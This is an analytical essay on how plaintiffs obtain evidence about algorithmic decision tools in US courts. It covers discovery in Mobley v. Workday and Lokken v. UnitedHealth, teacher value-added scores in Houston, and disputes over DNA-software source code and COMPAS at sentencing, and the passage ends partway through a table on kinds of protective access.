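The plaintiffs had been trying to get applicant data from Workday for at least a year. A discovery order of 19 May 2025 from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2025), records their request for "all applicant flow data" of several companies, which would show who applied and how far each person got. Workday answered that it did not own the data and that handing them over might break privacy laws. Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler decided this dispute and several others on 29 May 2026. *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, by Maatman, Brown and Underwood, describes her rulings in detail.

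Federal procedure requires a party to produce documents in its possession, custody or control. Beeler held that the plaintiffs had not shown that Workday controlled its customers' applicant data. Under Workday's standard contract, a customer "owns all right, title and interest" in its content, as the law firm CDF Labor Law (2026) notes. The plaintiffs relied on a clause that lets Workday produce a customer's data under a court order, but Beeler found this insufficient because the clause gave Workday no legal right to obtain the data from a customer on demand.

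The plaintiffs had also subpoenaed some of the customers, which are not parties to the lawsuit. Some replied that the plaintiffs should ask Workday. Beeler noted this and encouraged everyone to cooperate, but she did not order anyone to produce the data. A contract between Workday and its customers, which no applicant had signed, thus helped determine where the applicants had to look for evidence. They can still pursue the employers one by one, but each employer can raise its own objections and has only a small part of the data needed for a pooled analysis.

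She also refused to order Workday to hand over its bias-testing data because she found that attorney-client privilege covered it. The privilege protects confidential communications between a client and a lawyer for the purpose of legal advice. Workday had stated that its lawyers selected the data for the tests, that the overall purpose of the testing was legal advice and not business use, and that it had not given the data to a regulator. The plaintiffs argued that Workday had given up the privilege by mentioning its bias tests in an "AI Fact Sheet". Beeler disagreed because Workday had mentioned only that the tests existed.

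There is a reasonable case for protecting such tests, because a company that expects its opponents to read the results may decide not to test and so never find the faults. But the ruling also allows a vendor to tell customers that it checks for bias while withholding the findings from people it may have harmed. Maatman and colleagues, who write for corporate lawyers, advise companies to put bias testing under legal counsel so that it stays privileged. If many companies follow this advice, the best evidence about a tool may routinely be unavailable to the people it harms.

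The protection has limits. PYMNTS, a trade publication, reports that a company could lose it by testing mainly for business purposes or by disclosing the results to outsiders. The underlying data remain open to discovery, but that does not help much when the applicant data belong to customers who refer the plaintiffs back to the vendor. Workday would generally have to reveal the results to use them in its defence, because a party cannot both rely on privileged material and withhold it.

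The plaintiffs did win access to Workday's own workforce filings. These included the EEO-1 report, in which a company tells the federal government how many people of each sex and ethnic group it employs in each type of job, and documents concerning the Office of Federal Contract Compliance Programs, which oversees companies with government contracts. Beeler considered the filings relevant to what Workday knew about possible disparities, because Workday uses the same AI tools in its own hiring. She found them relevant whether Workday was alleged to be liable as an agent or as a direct employer, so Lin's decision in June to strike the direct-employer theory does not obviously undo her ruling. A request for applicants' names had become moot because the plaintiffs had said in their subpoenas that they did not need them.

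EEO-1 reports don't include age, and they count people who were hired, not those a tool rejected. According to Bot Mutiny, Workday said of the age claim in its November filings that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age because the discovery data contain no ages, and that the expert declined to give an opinion on causation. Ages might be estimated from graduation dates, such as the 1995 date on Mobley's CV, but that would also require younger applicants' CVs, and many people leave such dates out.

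Workday also points out that the plaintiffs report the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had enabled a feature and from nearly 500 that had not. This weakens any suggestion that a rejection alone shows that the software influenced it. It is little evidence about disparate impact, because most applicants for most jobs are rejected or hear nothing. A tool could halve older applicants' chances of an interview, and nearly all applicants of any age would still be rejected or hear nothing. The useful comparison would be between the success rates of older and younger applicants at both sets of employers.

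### What employers have to keep

Federal rules require employers to keep hiring records for one year, but the collective in this lawsuit reaches back to September 2020, and Mobley didn't sue until February 2023. An employer that rejected someone in October 2020 could normally delete the application a year later, before the suit began. After a discrimination charge, the duty to keep everything falls on the employer charged, but Mobley sued Workday, the vendor. Unless a subpoena or some other duty applied, many of Workday's customers may therefore have lawfully deleted the records the plaintiffs are now asking for.

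Under the Uniform Guidelines, employers should keep records of a selection procedure's impact by sex, race and ethnic group. If an employer has not done so, and a group is underrepresented in the job compared with the labour market, the federal agencies may infer that the procedure had an adverse impact. This resembles an adverse inference, but it doesn't bind courts. The Guidelines also don't cover age discrimination, and plaintiffs can hardly count on them now that the federal government has turned against disparate impact claims altogether.

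California's four-year rule is more useful to someone rejected by software. The state defines automated-decision data to include a system's inputs and outputs, so employers must keep a stored score along with the application. Its regulations also treat whether a company tested for bias, and the quality and results of the tests, as relevant evidence in a discrimination case, which gives companies a reason to disclose good results. Because Lin ruled that an agent can be directly liable under California law, a vendor such as Workday may have to keep automated-decision data too. But the rule took effect in October 2025, too late for most of the applications in the collective.

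New York City requires an outside audit instead of a long retention period. Its Local Law 144 forbids employers to use certain automated hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. Employers must publish a summary with the selection rate for each sex and ethnic group and the ratios between those rates, as in the example above. The auditor may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, a comparison the plaintiffs in *Mobley* lack. An employer that has used the tool before can rely on a pooled audit only if it contributed its own data.

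An applicant who believes a tool discriminated by race could cite the published ratios at the first step. She couldn't learn from them how the tool scored her, and the audit does not have to cover age or disability. Employers also largely decide for themselves whether their software plays a big enough part in hiring to fall under the law. Mills (2026), in *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims*, puts the maximum penalty at $1,500 per violation per day, but the city has seldom found violations. When New York's state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in December 2025, auditors found 17 possible breaches among 32 companies where the city's own check had found one.

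### Public enforcement after the 2025 executive order

In April 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14281, which directs federal agencies to stop enforcing the law on the basis of disparate impact. The order covers the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal employment discrimination law. Fisher Phillips notes in *Discrimination Lawsuit Over Workday's AI Hiring Tools Can Proceed as Class Action* that the order does not affect private lawsuits like Mobley's. An executive order cannot repeal Title VII or the age law. In June 2026 the Justice Department went further and issued a legal opinion on whether disparate impact liability under Title VII is constitutional. Kim and Eisler read the opinion as a sign that the administration will no longer pursue such claims, and add that a later administration can reverse it.

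The immediate loss was limited. The EEOC had filed a brief supporting Mobley in 2024, but Seyfarth Shaw's *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026) reports that the agency had never brought its own case over an employer's use of AI. Its power to investigate mattered more for evidence, because it can demand records from an employer before anyone has sued, at no cost to the person who complained. Without that help, applicants who suspect disparate impact depend on state agencies or on the kind of discovery that has occupied both sides in *Mobley* for more than a year.

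### Cleaner evidence for those who can get it

Kim and Eisler argue, against many legal scholars, that discrimination law can cope with algorithms. Those scholars argue that biased training data repeat past discrimination on a large scale, that nobody can scrutinise an opaque model, and that the legal steps suit human decisions better. Kim and Eisler answer that an algorithm applies the same criteria to everyone, and an expert can run it again with altered inputs. A manager may judge the same CV differently depending on mood, fatigue or the order of the pile, and nobody can repeat the decision under the same conditions. Even language models, whose answers vary, show stable patterns over many runs. In a study that Kim and Eisler cite, such models evaluated about 361,000 CVs and produced consistent racial and gender disparities.

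They contrast *Mobley* with *Wal-Mart v. Dukes* (2011), in which the Supreme Court refused to let about 1.5 million women sue together over pay and promotion. Thousands of Wal-Mart managers had used their own discretion, and the Court found no common practice behind their decisions. A screening tool is much easier to identify as a practice, and Lin called Workday's tool a unified policy. An opaque model doesn't block the plaintiff at the first step either, because she has to show what the tool does to each group, not how it works. For the third step, she could propose removing an input or retraining the model, and an expert could measure the difference.

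The argument is convincing for a tool that an expert can run. Its second step is weaker. Kim and Eisler expect a company to struggle if it cannot explain its own model, but employers have long defended tests by showing that people with high scores do the job better, without explaining why. The comparison with Wal-Mart also depends on how much the tool influences decisions. If recruiters ignore the scores at some employers and follow them closely at others, human discretion becomes an issue again. Lin answered in 2025 that unequal recommendations put older applicants on an unequal footing regardless of how recruiters use them, but she said this when the plaintiffs did not yet have to prove anything.

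Kim and Eisler accept that hardly any of these lawsuits have succeeded so far, but they blame a lack of information and consider the law itself sound. *Mobley* makes it hard to separate the two. The plaintiffs know which company's software they want to challenge, they have lawyers, and the court has let most of the case proceed. They still cannot run the test that Kim and Eisler describe, because Workday has the models, the employers have the applicant data, and the privilege covers Workday's own results. Rules on control, privilege and retention are also part of the law, and they have done much to keep these pieces of evidence apart.

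One of the three reforms that Kim and Eisler propose would let testers challenge algorithms in court after sending in fictitious applications. This can work well against a crude rule. The EEOC sued the tutoring company iTutorGroup over software that automatically rejected older applicants, and the company settled for $365,000 in 2023. According to the EEOC's complaint, an applicant discovered the rule by reapplying with a later date of birth and getting an interview. Subtler disparities take far more applications to detect. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between success rates of 6% and 9%, testers would need about 1,200 independent applications per group. They would also see only the employer's final answer, which reflects both the tool's score and whatever the recruiter did.

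Another proposal would make employers report their algorithms' results by protected group, as they now do for their workforce. This would supply the figures for the first step without a discovery dispute, but reports that copied the EEO-1 form's categories would leave out age and so would not help the people in Mobley's collective. The remaining reform would give regulators a right to see aggregate results, without source code or trade secrets. Federal agencies are unlikely to use such a right for disparate impact while the executive order stands, so state regulators would have to. California already requires companies to assess the risks of some high-risk data processing but, as Kim and Eisler point out, does not require them to file routine figures on how each group fared.

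## UnitedHealth's care predictions: showing that software, not a doctor, decided

In *Estate of Lokken v. UnitedHealth*, elderly patients and their families accuse a large US health insurer of letting software decide when to stop paying for nursing care. UnitedHealth says doctors made every decision to refuse payment. Workday sent the plaintiffs in its case to its customers for the data, but UnitedHealth can't do the same because its subsidiary, naviHealth, runs the software and employs the reviewers. The plaintiffs sued in November 2023, and the court has not yet ruled on whether software or doctors made the decisions.

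### From an estimated stay to a refusal

Gene Lokken, who was 91, broke his leg and ankle in May 2022. He had a Medicare Advantage plan, a privately run version of Medicare, the federal health insurance for older people. According to the plaintiffs' *First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2024), UnitedHealth paid for his care in a nursing facility from 1 July, as he started physical therapy. It stopped paying on 20 July, writing that more days there were "not medically necessary". His therapist's notes still recorded weakness and reduced movement. The family appealed and paid $12,000 to $14,000 a month until he died there a year later.

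The plaintiffs blame nH Predict, a tool that estimates how long a patient will need to stay by comparing their diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with a database of six million earlier patients. They allege that naviHealth set targets to keep stays within 1% of the estimate, and disciplined or dismissed employees who departed from it. These allegations rest largely on investigations by the health news site STAT. The plaintiffs also say that staff refuse to show patients the tool's reports, calling them proprietary. One plaintiff, Glennette Kell, says that after each denial she asked which doctor had made it, and UnitedHealth would not tell her.

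UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants’ Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) describes nH Predict as an aid to planning a patient's discharge. About 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, follow the patients and can approve more care but can't refuse it. If a coordinator is unsure, the case goes to one of about 122 medical directors, who are physicians and apply Medicare's criteria without relying on the tool.

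The company also acknowledges that coordinators use the tool to help decide when to review a patient's stay. The software could therefore affect a refusal without any doctor seeing its output. Suppose two similar patients have estimates of 14 and 21 days, and their coordinators schedule the reviews accordingly. The first patient faces a possible refusal a week earlier. The medical director could truthfully say that the estimate played no part in the medical judgement, even though it helped determine when that judgement was requested.

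### Why only the contract claims survived

Judge John Tunheim of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota dismissed five of the plaintiffs' seven state-law claims in his *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025). Federal Medicare law overrides state law on the subjects it regulates, which include how private plans decide what to cover. The five claims would have required him to judge aspects of the insurer's conduct, such as whether a refusal was reasonable, for which Medicare law already sets standards.

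The claims for breach of contract and of the related duty of good faith survived because UnitedHealth had promised in its policy documents that "Clinical Services Staff and Physicians make decisions" on members' care. Tunheim could compare that promise with the company's conduct without applying Medicare's standards. He also excused the plaintiffs from first completing Medicare's four levels of appeal, relying on their still untested allegations that UnitedHealth issued a new refusal whenever a patient won, and that it paid the few claims that got near the last level.

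The plaintiffs thus have to prove how UnitedHealth reached its decision, which patients can't observe, but not that Lokken needed more care. What would count as a breach is also unclear. If no doctor opened the file, the company broke its promise on almost any reading, but if a doctor looked at it for two minutes and followed the software, UnitedHealth can argue that a physician still decided. It might also argue that coordinators are "clinical services staff".

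### What UnitedHealth has to hand over

UnitedHealth asked to limit the first stage of discovery to whether nH Predict had replaced physicians in the named plaintiffs' own cases. Magistrate Judge Shannon Elkins of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota refused in her *Order* (2025) of 8 September. She expected endless arguments over which requests belonged to which stage, and noted that the company had resisted discovery from the start. Her decision matters because eight files might each contain a doctor's signature, and it takes a large number of files to tell whether the decisions doctors sign nearly always follow nH Predict's estimate.

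Six months later, in the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026), Elkins decided what the company had to produce.

| Subject | Ordered | Refused |
|---|---|---|
| The tool | How it works, its goals, who developed it, and whether they designed it to supplant doctors | Source code, data, rules and the medical guidelines behind it |
| Staff | Evaluations, pay and discipline of those who make post-acute care recommendations, from November 2017 | Disciplinary records of all naviHealth employees |
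| Oversight | Papers of UnitedHealth's AI Review Board on the tool, the board's members, and government investigations | Internal investigations into other algorithms |
| Individual refusals | Names of the coordinators and medical directors involved for 300 members | Names for the whole proposed class |

Being refused the source code probably does the plaintiffs little harm in this case. They could use it to help show that the estimates were poor, but not whether a doctor followed them. The plaintiffs lost more when Elkins excluded rehabilitation hospitals and long-term hospitals. A naviHealth employee had sworn that nobody used the tool there, and the plaintiffs could hardly have had evidence to the contrary, since the company holds the records that would confirm or contradict the statement.

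Elkins allowed documents from before July 2019, when UnitedHealth began using the tool, so that the plaintiffs could compare the two periods. She cited a 2024 Senate report, which found that the company's refusal rate for post-acute care more than doubled after the change. But naviHealth took over the reviews in the same month, so stricter reviewers could have produced the same increase without any software.

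UnitedHealth got until 29 April 2026 to comply. Its lawyers cited the difficulty of collecting records going back nearly nine years, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Judge gives UnitedHealth until April 29 to hand over AI claim denial*. On 1 September, Elkins let the company add a defence under the filed-rate doctrine, which broadly prevents courts from recalculating prices that a regulator has approved. The defence targets the plaintiffs' demand for a partial refund of their premiums. They argue in *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026) that members overpaid for human review they did not get. Under this theory, each member would not have to prove a right to more care, so losing it would make a class action harder.

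The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask the court to certify a class and set December 2027 as the date for the case to be ready for trial. Both dates may move, because in September Elkins extended a deadline for the plaintiffs' experts and asked for a new timetable. Three of the plaintiffs who were alive in April 2024 have since died.

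### Where the 90% error rate comes from

The *Class Action Complaint* (2023) alleges that UnitedHealth knew its model had a "90% error rate". The plaintiffs' amended complaint explains the figure by alleging that over 90% of patient claim denials are reversed through an internal appeal or before a federal administrative law judge. The plaintiffs plead this "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for something they believe but can't yet prove, and cite no source. Healthcare Dive, a trade publication, attributed the reversals to denials "from nH Predict", but the amended complaint refers to denials in general. UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026) denies the figure and suggests that it comes from data on the whole Medicare Advantage market.

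As worded, the figure also leaves out the appeals most like Lokken's. When a plan stops paying for a nursing stay, the patient first appeals to an outside body called a Quality Improvement Organization. Two of the plaintiffs, Carol Clemens and Frank Perry, repeatedly lost there. Kell won once and lost her next appeal two weeks later. These few cases can't establish a success rate either, but they show that the 90% figure doesn't represent every kind of appeal. The plaintiffs separately allege that over 80% of prior authorisation refusals are reversed, a figure they took from a senator's statement at a 2023 hearing. Those refusals concern care that has not yet begun.

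Even an accurate reversal rate would not measure how often the insurer was wrong. Let a be the share of refused patients who appeal, r the share of those appeals that succeed, and e the share of all refusals that were mistaken. If every appeal reaches the right answer, then

a × r ≤ e ≤ a × r + (1 − a)

The lower limit is the error rate if every refusal that wasn't appealed was correct, and the upper limit is the rate if all of those refusals were wrong. The plaintiffs put the appeal rate, *a*, at about 0.2%. Out of 100,000 refusals, 200 patients would then appeal and 180 would win, so the error rate could be anywhere from 0.18% to 99.98%. If half of all patients appealed and 90% of them still won, the range would narrow to between 45% and 95%. The 0.2% figure is doubtful here because it comes from a study of plans sold under the Affordable Care Act, which mostly cover people under 65.

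Patients with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate too high as an estimate of how many of all refusals were wrong. But some of the sickest patients may be unable to appeal, which would make it too low. The outcome of an appeal isn't always correct, either. The plaintiffs themselves allege that UnitedHealth often pays rather than contest a claim before a judge, and such a payment doesn't establish that the refusal was wrong.

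Measuring the model's own error separately would require comparing the number of days nH Predict estimates with the number a patient needed. The number of days the patient stayed is a poor substitute. Perry went home because he couldn't pay for more care. If coverage ends on the predicted date, many patients will leave at about that time, so the estimate will look more accurate the more refusals it causes.

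### The same defence in Illinois and Canada

Cen and colleagues group *Lokken* with other cases in which the defendant disputed the software's role. In *Huskey v. State Farm*, Black homeowners in Illinois allege that the insurer's software subjects their claims to more checks and delays than those of white homeowners. State Farm opposes a class action by arguing that its employees exercise discretion. The same argument succeeded in *Wal-Mart v. Dukes*.

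The strength of this argument depends on what the software does before an employee sees the claim. An employee can correct an amount the software suggests, but even a fair and careful employee can't give the homeowner back the weeks lost if the software sent the claim to a slower queue. State Farm would need to show how often its employees moved claims out of that queue, and the homeowners would need the same figures to respond.

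In *Mehrara v. Canada*, the visa dispute over the Chinook spreadsheets, the immigration department called the tool a user interface that gave officers a "visual representation of a client's information". But according to Cen and colleagues, the display could include a risk score from another algorithm, and officers could choose from ready-made reasons for refusal. Calling the tool just a display also made it easier to justify deleting the spreadsheets daily, since an agency would normally keep the decision and the application. Those records can't show whether an officer saw a high risk score next to the applicant's name.

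### What records of human review can show

The March 2026 order in *Lokken* covers policies, staff and oversight, but does not mention logs of individual reviews. The plaintiffs can question the people named as involved in 300 members' cases, but a medical director who handles many cases is unlikely to remember one from 2022. A log could be more reliable than memory if it covers everyone who influenced the decision.

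The system should first log when the output appeared and to whom. If the estimate appeared before the doctor signed the refusal, the log proves only that it could have influenced the doctor, because people open documents without reading them. A company could also keep the estimate out of the doctor's log by having coordinators copy it into their notes as a "target discharge date". The log therefore has to track the number when it is copied into notes and review schedules.

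A copy of what the reviewer had on screen would reveal such a number and show whether the therapist's notes were there. That matters in Lokken's case because his family alleges that UnitedHealth never reviewed his records, which UnitedHealth denies. But a reviewer may not read everything on screen, and a company could attach the whole medical file to every case so that each review looks thorough. Recording which pages the reviewer opened would help, but it would also mean closer surveillance of staff and another copy of sensitive medical data.

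The length of a review is easy to log but can be misleading. Two minutes may be enough for a doctor who already knows the patient, forty minutes may include a break, and reviewers who know they are being timed can leave the file open. Total working time is harder to fake. If 122 medical directors each worked 1,800 hours a year and together handled a hypothetical 400,000 cases, they could spend at most 33 minutes on each case on average. The real limit would be lower, since naviHealth also reviews care for other insurers.

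How often reviewers depart from the tool's estimate seems the most direct measure, but it depends on which cases are counted. In a hypothetical group of 1,000 patients who reach their predicted discharge date, coordinators extend 700 of the stays themselves and refer the other 300 to medical directors, who extend 15 and end 285. UnitedHealth could correctly say that its staff departed from the estimate in 71.5% of cases, and the plaintiffs could correctly answer that the doctors did so in only 5% of the cases referred to them. Close agreement may also mean that the tool predicts well, and a company can raise the departure rate at little expense by granting many patients one extra day.

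A better test would compare when coverage ended before and after the tool changed. If a new version shortened the estimate for a certain kind of patient from 20 days to 17, and UnitedHealth then began ending their coverage about three days earlier, the estimate was probably driving the refusals, unless the rules or the reviewers changed at the same time. If the end dates did not change, the company's account would be much more credible. The test requires the tool's version, the estimate and the coverage end date for each patient, but no source code.

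Targets help explain why reviewers agree with the software. Suppose a coordinator has 100 patients with estimates of 20 days each. A 1% margin on the total of 2,000 days allows 20 extra days, so a single patient who stays 20 days past the estimate uses up the allowance for all 100. Such a target would put heavy pressure on staff even if they were all formally free to depart from the estimate. But a target for the average is not an order to refuse a particular patient, and a document that mentions a target doesn't prove that managers enforced it. The evaluations and disciplinary records that Elkins ordered could help show whether they did. Those records can also mislead, since a manager can state a target only in conversation and record low productivity as the reason for a dismissal.

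## Teacher ratings and DNA software: secret programs in US courts

The patients suing UnitedHealth have to show who made the decision. Teachers in Houston and defendants in several criminal cases instead wanted to check a program's result. They needed to examine how the programs worked, which the vendors kept secret, and US courts have mostly refused to give them access.

### Houston's teacher scores

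Between 2011 and 2015, Houston's school district rated teachers partly with EVAAS, a program it licensed from the software company SAS. EVAAS compares the progress of a teacher's students on standardised tests with the state average. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas describes how the district converted the result into an index:

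index = score / standard error

A teacher with an index below −2 received the lowest of five ratings. From 2012 to 2014, student performance made up half of a teacher's appraisal, and the district aimed to retain no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective.

Suppose, to simplify, that a teacher's students improved by 5 points on average and that the standard error is 1.5. If the state average is 7.97 points, her index is −1.98. If it is 8.03, her index is −2.02 and she drops into the lowest rating. An error in other teachers' data can therefore change her rating even if the data for her own class is correct. The district told teachers that it could not correct one score alone. It would have to pay for a new analysis of the whole district, which might change everyone else's results.

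To recompute her score, a teacher would need the program, her students' earlier results and the results of the students used for comparison. She had a list of her students and general descriptions of the method. SAS also withheld the formulas and the software from the district, which never checked the scores it received. The teachers' expert saw far more of the code than any teacher could but still failed to reproduce the scores. Cen and colleagues point out that reproducing them would have required data on teachers and students across the district and the state, in addition to the source code.

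Education Week (2017) reports that the teachers' union sued in 2014 on behalf of nine teachers. They asked the court to stop the district from using the scores to end contracts, but did not ask for damages. Under the US Constitution, a public employer must give due process before it takes away a protected job, which includes giving the reason in enough detail for the employee to point out an error.

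In May 2017, Magistrate Judge Stephen Smith let the teachers' due-process claim go to trial, relying on a 1982 case about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs over positive drug tests. The controllers could not have their urine samples retested because the samples no longer existed. An appeals court held that a description of the laboratory's methods and a chance to question its director did not make up for this. Smith decided that the same reasoning applied to the teachers' scores.

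The district replied that the score was only one factor a hearing officer might consider, much as UnitedHealth says of its tool. Smith was not convinced, because the district had set targets for removing teachers with low scores and had made low scores a ground for not renewing a contract. He allowed the teachers to challenge their inability to check their scores but rejected their other claims, including the claim that the scores were too unreliable for any rational employer to use. One of their own experts had conceded that the scores correlate with a teacher's effect on test results, and the Constitution allows governments to use imprecise measures.

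The district also argued that due process did not entitle the teachers to put SAS out of business by exposing its trade secrets. Smith agreed, but held that the district could not use those secrets to justify violating its employees' rights. In his view, the proper remedy was to overturn the policy and leave the trade secrets alone. This put the burden on the district, which had chosen to base dismissals on a number it could not check.

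The case never reached trial. In October 2017 the district agreed not to use such scores to dismiss teachers as long as the scores remained unverifiable. The American Federation of Teachers said this ended the practice in Houston, because the district had no contractor willing or able to meet the court's standard. But teachers who had already left never learned whether their scores were correct. The remedy also applies only to public employers, since the constitutional right to due process does not bind private companies.

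An Idaho court, by contrast, let plaintiffs examine the formula. Cen and colleagues describe *K.W. v. Armstrong* (2016), in which people with developmental disabilities challenged a tool that had cut their care budgets. The plaintiffs obtained the tool's training data, the weight of each variable, and the inputs and outputs for every participant. The state had built the tool itself, so no vendor was trying to keep the formula secret. The plaintiffs also asked for records of accuracy and bias tests, but the state had never run any. The court ordered the state to redesign the tool and test it regularly.

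### TrueAllele in California and New Jersey

TrueAllele, a program from the company Cybergenetics, interprets DNA samples that are very small or contain a mixture of several people's DNA. It calculates a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the DNA data if the suspect contributed / probability of the data if an unrelated person did instead

A ratio of one million means that the data are a million times more probable if the suspect contributed than if the suspect did not. Nobody can compare this figure with a known correct value. The figure depends on choices in the program, such as how many contributors to assume and how to treat faint signals.

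In 2012, police in Long Beach, California, arrested Martell Chubbs for the 1977 murder of a 17-year-old. A laboratory estimated that about one in 10,000 African Americans would have the DNA profile it found. TrueAllele later produced a likelihood ratio of 1.62 quintillion. The two figures measure somewhat different things, but the gap was large enough that the defence asked for the program's source code. The trial judge ordered its disclosure and planned a protective order to limit who could see it. When the prosecution still refused, the judge excluded the TrueAllele results.

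The California Court of Appeal overturned the disclosure order in *People v. Superior Court (Chubbs)* (2015). The court required the defence to show that the trade secret was relevant and necessary to its case. According to Cen and colleagues, the court reasoned that the defence had less need for the code given the published articles, the patents and its own understanding of the method. Cybergenetics reports that Chubbs pleaded no contest in 2016 and was sentenced to seven years and eight months.

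New Jersey's Appellate Division reached the opposite conclusion in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), which concerned a fatal shooting in Jersey City. TrueAllele had linked Pickett to a revolver and a ski mask that police found along his escape route. The court held that he was entitled to the source code, test records, bug reports and change logs under a protective order, so that his expert could challenge the software before the judge decided whether to admit the results.

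The New Jersey judges considered separately whether the method is scientifically valid and whether the code carries it out correctly. Articles about the method can't establish that the code is correct. The prosecution cited 36 validation studies, seven of them peer-reviewed, but TrueAllele's developer, Mark Perlin, had written six of those seven and advised on the other. The version used in Pickett's case was also newer than every study.

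Pickett still had to show a particular need for the code. The court told judges to consider whether the request has a rational basis (including expert support), how specific it is, how they can protect the vendor's property, and any other circumstances of the case.

### A rule that the documentation left out

Part of Pickett's evidence of need concerned a different program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), which New York City's medical examiner had developed and used in thousands of criminal cases. A federal judge ordered the city to produce the code in 2016. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer who later advised Pickett's defence, found that FST did not follow the method its developers had validated.

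Programs like FST calculate a ratio for each of several places in the DNA, called loci, and multiply the ratios. FST silently dropped a locus when certain frequencies added up to more than 0.97. Neither its publications nor its validation documents mentioned this rule. Dropping a locus removes all the evidence it contained, including any that favours the defendant. If 14 loci give a combined ratio of 1,000 and the fifteenth gives 0.2, the correct result is 200, but a program that drops the fifteenth reports 1,000. Software experts told the New Jersey court that FST's rule tended to overstate the likelihood of guilt. The medical examiner has since stopped using the program.

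STRmix, TrueAllele's main competitor, is a less clear example than FST of how reading the code can reveal what testing misses. The New Jersey Appellate Division cited STRmix's coding errors too, but accepted the prosecution's point that testing had found errors before anyone examined the code. This gives some support to vendors who say that testing is enough. STRmix (2021) says that several briefs in the case contained incorrect statements about its software.

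Cen and colleagues found 24 proceedings in which defendants had sought TrueAllele's source code. Courts declined to order disclosure in 21 of them. They refused under several legal standards for scientific evidence, including the federal-style standard that asks whether anyone can test a method. The three successful requests were among the more recent, and each pointed to errors that independent reviewers had found in comparable software. These defendants could justify access partly because a court had already granted access to another developer's program.

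Many of the 21 refusals relied on a 2012 Pennsylvania ruling rather than a separate examination of TrueAllele. The Pennsylvania court had relied on two validation studies without mentioning that Perlin took part in both. The New Jersey judges called the resulting line of cases a "house of cards". Judges have also protected other programs. In *California v. Superior Court (Dominguez)*, according to Justia, an appeals court set aside an order to produce STRmix and its source code.

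### A secret score at sentencing

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty in Wisconsin to two charges arising from a drive-by shooting. A program called COMPAS rated him high risk on all three of its reoffending scales, and the judge cited the scores, among other factors, when sentencing him to six years in prison. The vendor, Northpointe, treated the weights in its formula as a trade secret.

In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court held that Loomis had received due process because he could see his scores and check the criminal history and questionnaire answers behind them. It required future reports with a COMPAS score to carry a written warning that the weights are secret and that no study had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population. Cen and colleagues note that the court nevertheless credited a New York study as evidence that the tool was reliable. The warning lets a judge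 treat the score with caution but doesn't help a defendant find out whether his own score is wrong.

The two rulings may differ because Loomis could check his own inputs and the Wisconsin court did not regard his score as decisive. Houston's teachers could not check all the data behind their scores, and their employer had set targets based on those scores. It is still uncomfortable that teachers at risk of losing their jobs got more protection from an unverifiable score than a man facing prison did.

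### A test for deciding how much access to give

Cen and colleagues describe a privatization of proof, in which claimants face a circular demand for facts that only the records contain. They trace it to seven sources of asymmetry: the model, its data, its documentation, its logs, technical expertise, computing power and infrastructure (the tools needed to run an analysis). A claimant may overcome one and still be blocked by another. In Houston, for example, an expert had much of the code but lacked the data.

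One kind of access on this list can sometimes replace another. An expert who has the raw DNA data, for example, can run them through other programs. Cybergenetics has published such a comparison for the Chubbs evidence. The lowest result, from a simple method, was 10,000, while STRmix reached about 25 quadrillion and TrueAllele 1.62 quintillion. All the results pointed towards Chubbs, which makes a gross error in TrueAllele less likely, and the comparison did not require TrueAllele's code. But it does not explain why the results differ so much. Even two versions of the same program, LikeLTD, differed by a factor of more than 1,600.

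Cen and colleagues propose a three-part test for judges. First, the judge compares what each side has in the seven categories. The request fails if the claimant can already prove her claim, or if she could not prove it even with everything the other side has.

The second step asks whether

benefit of requested access / risk of requested access ≥ benefit of baseline access / risk of baseline access

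Baseline access is the minimum needed to reproduce the elements of the claim. The benefit is what the claimant would have to spend to get equivalent access herself. The risk is what the vendor could lose, adjusted for how likely the loss is.

In the third step, the vendor can offer an alternative, such as a neutral expert or a secure computer. The alternative must work equally well for what the claimant wants to prove and must not lower the ratio from the second step. A vendor that values secrecy most could also accept an adverse inference.

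Pickett would pass the first step. His expert could not tell whether the code followed the method, and could have used the materials Cybergenetics held to investigate. For the second step, suppose the baseline is a working copy of the program, which Cybergenetics priced at $60,000 in *Chubbs*. If lending it out has an expected loss of $5,000, the ratio is 12. Suppose also that rebuilding the source code would cost $3 million, that a leak would cost the company $20 million, and that a protective order keeps the chance of a leak at 1%. The expected loss is then $200,000 and the ratio is 15, above the baseline's 12, so the request passes. At a 2% chance of a leak, the ratio is 7.5, below the baseline, and the request fails. All these figures except the $60,000 are invented, and a real judge would also have to guess at them.

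Pickett's lawyers could answer that a working copy is the wrong baseline, because only the code can show whether the program implements its method. The request would then equal the baseline and pass automatically. The test improves on arguing about secrecy in general by moving the argument to the minimum the claimant needs, but it doesn't settle that argument. It also leaves safeguards until the third step, although they affect the risk in the second. Without a protective order, the chance of a leak might be 10%, and Pickett's request would fail before anyone discussed safeguards. Judges should therefore consider safeguards from the start.

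In the third step, Cybergenetics would have offered the supervised inspection it proposed in the real case. An expert could read the code but not run it, so this would not match what Pickett asked for. If the company still refused, the prosecution could go without the TrueAllele results, as the trial judge in *Chubbs* had decided. This resembles the Houston remedy because the vendor keeps its secret and the state gives up the evidence.

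### Between full secrecy and publication

A protective order is a court order that limits who may see confidential material and what they may do with it. It can accompany several kinds of access, which differ in what an expert can learn.

| Kind of access | What an expert can learn | What she may miss |
|---|---|---|
| The vendor demonstrates the program or runs test cases for her | How it handles those cases | Problems in cases that nobody tried |
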